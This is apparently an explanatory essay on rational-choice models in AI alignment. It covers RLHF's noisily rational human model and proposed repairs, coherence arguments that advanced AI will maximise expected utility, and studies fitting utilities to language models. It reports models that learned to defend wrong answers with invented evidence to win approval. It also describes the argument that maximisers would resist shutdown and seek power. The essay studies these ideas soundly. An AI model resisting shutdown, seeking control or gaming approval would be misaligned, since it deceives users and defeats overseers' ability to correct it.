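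The raters who pick the long answer 57% of the time may value it at 0.8 and overrate its length. They may instead value it at 1.3 because they like thorough answers, and make no systematic mistake. Or they may dislike it and tend to choose what they dislike. Collecting more comparisons cannot show which account is correct, because all three predict the same picks.

Scientists usually deal with rival explanations of the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this fails too. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour are these:

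- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational, and exactly what she does is what she wants to avoid.
- She wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.

Any sensible explanation of a person's behavior has a reversed version, in which she wants the opposite and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. The reversed version takes hardly any extra code to describe, and a system that chose it would work towards the worst outcome for her.

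Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. It has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They concluded that researchers must add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that no observation can supply these assumptions. Asking people to assess their own rationality does not avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky's experiments, in which subjects disagreed about the Allais paradox and sometimes changed their minds.

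People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, so the problem isn't hopeless. They must share some assumptions, which researchers could try to build into a system. But the theorem means that calling the extra 0.5 for length a bias is a judgement about the raters. Infante and colleagues made a related complaint about economists who claim to find a rational agent inside each biased person.

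Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few added assumptions would let a system learn human biases. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that assumes the wrong bias may draw an absurd conclusion. If it assumes she is a hyperbolic discounter, it may infer that she enjoys working late into the night and delete the draft so she can write it again.

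Shah and colleagues ran experiments with simulated people who moved around a grid towards rewards. Some discounted the future hyperbolically, some overestimated or underestimated their chance of slipping off course, and some saw only nearby rewards. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned, then used it to infer what they wanted. To get around the impossibility result, they either gave the system some tasks with known rewards or assumed that the people were close to rational.

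Learning the bias could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned only approximately, which reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias raised it. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. The network was a 2019 design, and Shah and colleagues expected such methods to improve with better planners. The methods' assumptions are harder to replace, because in real life a system seldom has tasks where somebody already knows exactly what a person wants.

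### How wrong the model can safely be

If nobody has a perfect model of people, it matters how much damage an imperfect one does. Researchers have mostly studied this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward from someone's behavior, such as how they drive. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a method assuming perfect rationality tolerates no error in that assumption, whereas one assuming Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, later worked out exactly when a wrong model keeps the error in the inferred reward below a chosen limit.

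Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Their proof, however, requires the person's odd behaviour to occur at exactly the actions the system observed. Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person, so improving the model lowers this limit. Roughly, the condition means that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but small errors in the model did little harm in their experiments, including one with real people's behaviour.

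This is encouraging for the noisily rational model, but even an error of limited size can reverse a close ranking. In the example with two answers, the raters' true values differ by only 0.2, so an error of 0.5 in one of them can put the worse answer first.

Some mistaken assumptions about people are also much worse than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a shopper who buys the product in the flashy packet because she couldn't properly judge the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she values flashy packets. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst for her true preferences among the options the robot assumes she had, and the robot infers the opposite of what she wants.

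People may also still be discovering what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied a system that watches someone learn, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They assumed only that the viewer's choices become, on average, nearly as good as the best available one. The system can then learn which genre she likes best, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she values the others, so it may not learn whether she prefers comedies to horror.

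A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beyond a hole. A rational walker keeps away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so her route doesn't show which one she prefers. An overoptimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is overoptimistic learns more from her route than from the rational walker's.

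### Four repairs

Several researchers have tried to improve the model of the human without giving up reward learning. Of these attempts, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) borrows most openly from behavioural economics. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues derived it from prospect theory in *KTO* (2024). It learns from single answers that people have marked as good or bad, so it does not need comparisons between answers. It defines an answer's reward as the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of giving that answer to the original model's. A value function then turns the reward into a gain or loss relative to a reference point.

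| Part of prospect theory | What KTO does with it |
|---|---|
| Reference point | Keeps it, as an estimate of the average reward of the model's answers |
| Diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses | Keeps it, but replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function with an S-shaped logistic curve |
| Loss aversion | Makes it adjustable, with equal weights for good and bad answers by default |
| Probability weighting | Drops it |

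Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped probability weighting because people never see the probabilities of a language model's possible answers. They also replaced the power function in the value curve because it made training numerically unstable. KTO favours diminishing sensitivity over loss aversion, the reverse of the economists' choice.

KTO's main rival was direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but still assumes Bradley–Terry. With one model, switching from direct preference optimisation to KTO raised the score on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. Removing KTO's reference point lowered that score by four percentage points. Replacing the curve with a straight line cut the score on another set of reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%. Counting bad answers twice as heavily as good ones, which is close to the loss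 aversion that Tversky and Kahneman measured, reduced that score to 30.5%.

These tests measure the trained model's skill at mathematics and reasoning. They suggest that the S-shaped curve is a good training formula, perhaps because it limits the influence of answers that people mislabelled. They are not evidence that KTO describes the people who gave the feedback. If it did, one would expect realistic loss aversion to help.

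A second repair lets the rationality parameter, k, vary. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (May 2026), Horter, Markham and colleagues used an AI model to estimate the chance that a cognitive bias lay behind each choice. The higher the chance, the lower they set k for that comparison, and the less the comparison affected the reward. They trained models on data in which three out of four labels favoured a biased answer. The trained model answered correctly about 1.8% of the time with a fixed k and 67.6% of the time with a varying k, compared with 42.4% for a model without this training.

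The improvement is large, but Horter and colleagues simulated the biased labels and used questions with known correct answers. The method also depends on the AI judge. For types of bias that the judge recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one percentage point.

The method would rank A above the long answer B if the judge cut k by more than about a quarter whenever B won. That would correct the raters if they were wrong to reward length, but overrule them if they liked the detail. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long found people to be less rational. Armstrong and Mindermann said researchers would need this kind of normative assumption. It is easy to defend for the Linda problem, where one answer is logically impossible, but harder where the supposed bias might be a preference.

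A third approach models what raters believe about the system they are training. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If it doesn't, training on her preference could send it over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues proved that, in simple settings, the harm from such a false belief grows at most in proportion to the error.

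Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether beliefs affect ratings. Before comparing clips of a self-driving car, some participants watched a video of it driving safely and others watched it crash. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Each group had 46 people after exclusions, and neither differed significantly from a group that had seen no video. The researchers recommend showing raters what the system can really do, which takes little effort and does not require anyone to decide which preferences are irrational.

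Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more general fix, resource rationality, the theory that many apparent mistakes come from making good use of limited time and computation. Acting from habit, for example, avoids the effort of planning. A system that assumes resource rationality can infer a person's goal from a failed plan, and can give more weight to a decision the person thought about for longer. The theory also predicts which errors people will make, so researchers do not need to list every known bias.

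Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that resource rationality may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it favours explanations in which people are trying to achieve something sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea, but thought that it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice and that it assumed human goals were roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

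Resource rationality builds on Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, but it usually restores the maximising agent that Simon rejected and adds a cost for thinking. Researchers can then explain almost any choice by assuming a suitable cost, unless they measure that cost separately. Most of this work also still represents preferences as a single number, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit.

### What current training still assumes

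The best defence of the noisily rational model of humans is that systems trained with it have been useful. Hong and colleagues, who study the model's failures, write that it has had great success in many applications. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that RLHF and direct preference optimisation have consistently improved language models more than training on example answers alone. Researchers can also solve the model, estimate it from data that is easy to collect, and combine it with standard training methods.

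*From Approximation to Emergence* defends the Bradley–Terry formula in similar terms. The paper treats the reward as a local approximation of whatever raters were responding to in the answers they saw, so using the formula does not commit anyone to the view that human values are a single number. This as-if defence is reasonable as long as new answers resemble the ones the raters saw.

But training pushes the language model toward whatever answers score highly, and these may be unlike any that the raters compared. Hausman's warning about used cars applies here, since a short test drive is weak evidence of how a car will perform on later journeys. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes models that learned through RLHF to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. People approved of their answers more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. Even a reward that predicts approval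 accurately is therefore not enough when the system can raise approval without doing better work.

Developers now rely less on human raters. Some have an AI model compare answers, often against written principles, as Anthropic does in its Constitutional AI method. Smart and colleagues found a growing number of papers that replace people with AI judges because human raters are slow, expensive or unreliable. Developers often keep the same formula even when an AI makes the comparisons. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the labels for a Bradley–Terry reward model may come from ordinary raters, experts, AI feedback or automatic checks.

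An AI judge may apply written principles more consistently than a crowd of raters, and the principles make some of the developers' normative assumptions public. But a consistent judge can still make systematic errors. Horter and colleagues cite evidence that language models pick up people's cognitive biases from their training text and feedback. If a single judge favours long answers, all its comparisons will be biased toward them.

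Automatic checks depart further from the old model. When a program tests whether code runs or a mathematical answer is correct, the result can serve as the reward without a theory of how people choose. The system still maximises a reward, and someone still has to decide what the program should test. It is unclear how much of the leading laboratories' training now depends on each kind of feedback. The noisily rational human may no longer matter much for code and mathematics. But no program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful or whether advice suits the person who asked for it, so developers still have to rely on people's judgement for these.

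## The expected-utility maximiser as a model of advanced AI

Alignment researchers have applied the rational-choice model to AI systems as well as to the people who train them. In 2015 the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman wrote in *Science* that AI researchers aim to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. A machine might fit the model better than people, who had turned out to fit it poorly. Many early warnings about advanced AI described such a machine maximising expected utility with a badly chosen utility function. One of the four theses that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise treats expected utility as the standard for AI systems.

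Nobody writes a utility function into a modern language model, so researchers need another reason to expect advanced systems to behave as if they had one. The best known is the coherence argument, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro sketched in 2007 and 2008 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, later developed.

### From sure losses to a utility function

The argument starts from the money pump, the cycle of trades that economists use to defend transitivity. Suppose an AI system rents computing power for a company. It prefers data centre B to A, C to B, and A to C, and it will pay $1 for each switch to one it prefers. A broker moves it from A to B, then to C, then back to A, which leaves it with $3 less. If the broker can make a trade every second, the system loses $86,400 a day.

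The coherence argument extends this example to all the axioms and then to advanced AI in general:

1. A trader can lead an agent that violates any axiom of expected utility theory into a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not accept sure losses, because developers, competition and the systems themselves will remove such weaknesses.
3. Advanced AI systems will therefore satisfy the axioms, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem they will behave as if they maximised expected utility.
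4. A system that behaves this way will usually resist being switched off and will seek money, computing power and control, because these help with almost any goal.

Savage had defended the axioms as rules that people accept on reflection, but the coherence argument is a prediction, a difference the philosopher Elliott Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Outside AI safety, people mostly use money pumps to argue that agents ought to satisfy an axiom, while alignment researchers use them to predict that sufficiently advanced agents will. The prediction can fail even if the norm is sound, because it also depends on how developers build the system and who trades with it. Thornley adds that the claim about losses is not a theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result follows from their axioms alone, but a money pump works only under further assumptions about how the agent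 chooses.

### Violations that nobody can exploit

The money-pump argument is most convincing as a defence of transitivity. For continuity, no one has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Suppose a hospital's AI system considers a patient's death so bad that it will pay one cent for any reduction in the risk, even one in a trillion. This violates continuity, under which some risk must be small enough to accept for a cent. But these trades don't guarantee a loss, because each cent buys a reduction in risk.

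Thornley mainly criticises the assumption of completeness, which says that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose a charity's AI system has no preference between funding a clinic and funding a school. It isn't indifferent either, because then adding $1 to the clinic's grant would make it prefer the clinic, and it doesn't. The system starts with the clinic plus $1. If someone offers it the school instead, it may accept, because it doesn't prefer what it has. If it is then offered the clinic without the extra $1, it may accept that too, and it will have lost $1 and gained nothing.

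The system can avoid this loss without completing its preferences if it never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. When someone offers the plain clinic, it remembers that it gave up the clinic plus $1, and it keeps the school. The money pump works only against an agent that ignores its past choices. Thornley thinks advanced agents will probably not ignore theirs, and remembering a previous offer does seem a modest requirement for them.

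An agent with incomplete preferences is harder to analyse. Aumann (1962), in *Utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out much of the mathematics. Such an agent can still have a utility function that gives a higher number to whichever option it prefers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. Many different functions fit the same agent, and there may be no single best option. If a charity's AI system funds a school, an observer cannot conclude that the system considers the school better than the alternatives.

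### Whether advanced AI would avoid losses

The expectation that advanced AI will avoid sure losses resembles Alchian's argument that competition leaves only profitable firms. Developers keep the systems that perform best and discard the others, which should remove weaknesses, but as with firms, only those that hurt performance in practice. The system that rents computing power loses money from its circular preferences only if a broker discovers them, can supply all three data centres, and gets it to keep trading.

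Satisfying the axioms also offers little protection against the usual ways people take advantage of each other. An expected-utility maximiser can still believe a fraudster's lies or buy shares from a trader who knows they will fall. A developer with a limited budget might do better to train a system to recognise fraud than to make its preferences perfectly consistent.

Some successful organisations have never removed this kind of inconsistency. Suppose three directors rank three plans. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, the same cycle as in the money pump. Companies still let their boards vote despite strong competition. Either these cycles rarely do much harm, or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

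Full consistency also requires an enormous amount of computation. Just 100 yes-or-no facts about the world have more than a million trillion trillion possible combinations, and an exact maximiser must behave as if it had weighed them all. Critics have argued from such numbers that no real machine can maximise expected utility over a detailed picture of the world, although a system can reduce the computation by grouping similar situations together or finding approximate answers. The forecast is then that AI systems will roughly maximise expected utility in the situations they meet most often, and it does not cover how they will behave in unusual ones.

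AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defends a weaker conclusion of this sort. It argues that advanced AI need not satisfy the axioms or even pursue goals, but that systems which already pursue goals to some degree will probably face some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards pursuing goals. This claim is much easier to believe, but it leaves the strength of the pressure open. A system could remain about as inconsistent as a company board if the pressure is weak.

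### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued that we could infer nothing about what an advanced AI system does from the fact that it satisfies the axioms. Grace (2021) explains his point with the example of a creature that lies on the ground twitching. It can also be an expected-utility maximiser, with a utility function that gives 1 to whatever twitch it makes next and 0 to everything else.

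The same relabelling works for the system that lost $3. Perhaps it valued data centre B most in the first second, C in the second and A in the third, and so got what it preferred each time. Economists debating the Allais paradox can prevent such relabelling by agreeing beforehand that outcomes are sums of money. A researcher forecasting the behaviour of a machine that nobody has built cannot fix the outcomes in this way, because the researcher does not know what the machine will value.

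Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, finds a related problem with the money-pump argument if an agent may care about anything at all. An agent that cares about the order of its trades, or about having kept a promise, may end up with less money without being worse off by its own standards. Ruling out such concerns at the start would mean assuming much of what the argument was supposed to prove.

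Yudkowsky's own examples do specify the goal. In one, a hospital administrator cares only about the number of lives saved. If she pays £2 million for a treatment that saves one life but refuses to spend £500,000 on equipment that would save five, she could save more lives for less money. To avoid such waste, she has to value a life consistently across her decisions. The argument is sound for anyone with her goal, but it does not show that a machine will have such a goal.

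In *On expected utility*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that being representable as an expected-utility maximiser is not trivial in the sense that matters, because the theory constrains an agent's choices once the outcomes are fixed. He discusses a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. An agent that values every life equally must take the gamble, which saves ten lives on average, even though it will save nobody 99% of the time. Such an agent would be alarming to work with, but because of its particular utility function rather than the axioms.

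Other utility functions are much less alarming because they can cover actions and histories as well as results. Suppose one program always makes the most profitable trade, legal or not. A second program makes the same trade if it is legal and otherwise does nothing. The second program maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to following this rule and 0 to breaking it. It has no circular preferences that someone could exploit to take its money, and it will not break the law to make more. Similarly, a chess program plays far better than any human while choosing only among legal moves, and it never interferes with its opponent's clock to win.

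### What defenders say about training and self-modification

Defenders of the argument can reply that such constrained agents are possible but that developers are unlikely to end up with them, because results are easier to measure than conduct. A trading firm knows its profit every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, so feedback on profit will shape a trading system far more than feedback on legality. A constrained system may also lose to unconstrained rivals.

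This reply is plausible, but it relies on claims about training methods and competition, not on the axioms. It also has practical answers. A bank does not want a trading system that breaks the law, and a developer could train an unconstrained system first, then train another to imitate only its acceptable actions. That might roughly double the cost of training, and it would be dangerous if the first system were powerful enough to do harm before anyone could copy it.

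Grace points out that the case for concern about AI does not depend on the axioms. A company board with circular preferences, for example, can still bankrupt a competitor. If AI systems pursue goals very competently, they will probably be better than people at getting what they want, and any mismatch between their goals and ours is a serious risk.

Another defence concerns machines that can rewrite themselves. An agent with a utility function would normally choose to keep it, because a version of itself with a different function would take actions that the agent now rates lower. An agent with circular preferences is not stable in this way. Some defenders therefore treat the expected-utility maximiser as a guess about what a system will be like once it has finished changing itself, and claim only that it is the least obviously unstable design described so far.

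It isn't clear, though, that an inconsistent agent would want to repair itself. The system that rents computing power prefers A to C. To break the circle, it might create a successor that prefers C to A. That successor would pay $1 to move from A to C, which the original system considers worse.

Machines that can rewrite themselves may have a reason to reject the usual argument for the independence axiom. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the system for $100. On heads, it pays the system $10,000, but only if it predicts that the system would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being a system that would pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains the system nothing. A system that could rewrite itself before the toss would make sure that it paid anyway, and on tails it would then be acting for the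 sake of an outcome that had not happened.

The usual defence of independence assumes that a rational agent ignores possibilities of this sort, an assumption Machina rejected in 1989. In a 2022 online discussion among alignment researchers, one participant concluded that utility theory is a mistake even as a theory of ideal agents. On this view, a rational agent may have a utility function but need not have one. The example requires a predictor that few systems will ever meet, but defenders can't easily dismiss it as far-fetched, because arguments about self-modification also concern an idealised limit.

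### Keeping the model for lack of a better one

Participants in the same discussion also explained why the field has kept the model. One thought the main cause was that researchers have no good formal account of goal-directed systems weaker than expected-utility maximisers, so they don't really know how to reason about them. This researcher noted that completeness is a very strong assumption, but that without it the utility function is no longer unique. Another warned that a broader class of agents would have fewer fixed properties to reason from, which could make the alignment problem harder to study.

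Economists have given nearly the same reasons, Sargent for rational expectations and Grether and Plott for the standard theory of choice. The alignment researcher was diagnosing a problem more than defending the practice, and blamed the missing formalisms for an overemphasis on maximisers. Cherrier makes a similar point in describing a tractability trap.

The model's convenience is less useful in alignment research than in economics because its predictions have been harder to check. An economist who makes unrealistic assumptions about consumers can still compare a sales forecast with the next year's sales. For most of the time that alignment researchers have used the model, they had no advanced AI systems to compare it with.

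Researchers can also defend the maximiser as a hard test case. If a safety method could control an agent that pursued its goal consistently and relentlessly, it might well control a less determined one. This argument holds for only some methods. A method that infers a system's goals from its past choices, for instance, depends on those choices being consistent, so it would be less reliable with an incoherent system than with a perfect maximiser.

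### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers can now test language models for the consistency that the argument predicts. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 510, on subjects from global politics to the models' own survival. They used Thurstone's 1927 model to estimate a utility for each outcome. The choices were largely transitive and stable when repeated, and larger, more capable models were more consistent. Some preferences were ones no developer had intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

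Mazeika and colleagues fixed the outcomes in advance, so the models' choices could have failed to fit a utility function. This makes their result informative in a way that the twitching creature's utility function is not. But a list of choices may fit a utility function without revealing values that extend to new cases. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether the models' choices reveal such values.

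They took outcomes from the same list and wrote six variations on each, three better and three worse, making a seven-step ladder. A ladder about privacy might run from a law that lets the police read everyone's messages to one that protects all of them. The researchers compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a weak privacy law to some other outcome, it should also prefer a strong one to that outcome. A model that prefers the strong law to the weak law, the weak law to the other outcome, and the other outcome to the strong law has the circular preferences of the money pump.

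Ajayi and colleagues kept 100 ladders whose order another AI model had confirmed. They counted how often a model's support for the ladder statement never fell from one step to the next:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
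| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average across all 16 versions tested was 59.5%. When the models compared two laws on the same ladder directly, they picked the stronger one about 97% of the time, but their choices did not consistently reflect that ranking when they compared either law with something else.

The measure is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently, an average of 59.5% over six steps would mean each step was in order about 92% of the time. A smooth rising curve also fitted most of the data well. But a model that ignores the ladder passes the test, since its support never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its choices clearly followed the ladder in 58% of comparisons, the smallest share of any model. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore come from not responding to the differences.

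The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model was more coherent than the largest, so the results do not support the claim that coherence grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Coherence also varied by subject, with reasoning models keeping the ladder in order 89% of the time for questions about human and animal life but only 39% for questions about personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, where people dispute the limits of freedom more than the value of saving lives.

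### Reasoning and the axioms

Most models in the table became more coherent when they could reason before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence directly, and also found that several families of models satisfied these axioms more often with reasoning. The researchers thought models without reasoning broke the axioms too often for anyone to fit utility functions to them.

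They then studied a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. It came close to maximising expected money. Such a model would choose a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5, because the gamble pays $10 on average. Qwen3-4B gave probabilities almost exactly their stated weight, valued the second $100 about as much as the first, and showed little of the loss aversion that Tversky and Kahneman measured in people. But like people faced with Ellsberg's urn, it preferred known odds to unknown ones, and it did so almost every time.

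This model fits expected utility theory better than Tversky and Kahneman's graduate students did. But when Tak and colleagues told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds, and its compliance with the axioms fell modestly. A frightened person may also refuse a good bet, but few people change so completely because someone asks them to. The gambles also resemble textbook exercises, so a model trained on many textbooks may have learned to calculate averages in such exercises without valuing money that way elsewhere.

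### Preferences that did not work as incentives

A utility function would be more worrying if it guided what a model does outside a questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether it does in seven language models. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a utility function to most of the answers. The function predicted 94.4% of the remaining choices.

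Next they gave the models writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each task was part of a competition, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the model had ranked that outcome near the top of its list, and in the other near the bottom. A panel of three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

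| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause for the sponsor to fund, against no sponsor | 40.5% |

The models' preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, since 51.2% is within the margin of error of an even split. The other comparisons rule out some easy explanations. The models could write better when told to in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the judges could tell the difference. The models also wrote worse when the cause was harmful, so what the sponsor would fund had some effect on them.

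The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and a model that does not expect its essay to save anyone has no reason to try harder. Preferences may also have more effect on other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The experiment does show that a utility function can predict one kind of choice very accurately and still fail to predict another kind of behaviour, and the representation theorem does not guarantee that it will predict both.

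### Training towards the axioms or away from them

Economists could teach a few subjects to avoid preference reversals, but they could not redesign the population to fit their models. AI developers can change how their systems behave, so whether the expected-utility maximiser is a good model of advanced AI depends partly on what they choose to build.

Training already seems to have large effects. In the study by Ajayi and colleagues, a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text kept the ladders in order 10.1% of the time, against 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers measured it. They read the unfinished model's probabilities directly, so even a tiny dip counted against it, whereas the finished models mostly gave the same answer every time. Still, the gap is much larger than any difference that reasoning made.

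Ajayi and colleagues want developers to go further and reward models for coherent values. They argue that nobody can trust an agent whose choices in one situation don't help predict its choices in the next, and they cite work in which training for consistency made models less prone to flattery and harder to trick into breaking their rules. They think trust also requires the values to be reasonable; the early warnings described a perfectly coherent system with bad values.

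Thornley has proposed training AI systems to lack any preference between outcomes in which people switch them off at different times. Such a system could work hard at its task while running, with no reason to delay or prevent shutdown. The proposal deliberately violates completeness and relies on the point that an agent with incomplete preferences need not be open to exploitation. Developers would still have to check that this gap in the system's preferences survived further training, including any training that AI systems carry out on their successors.
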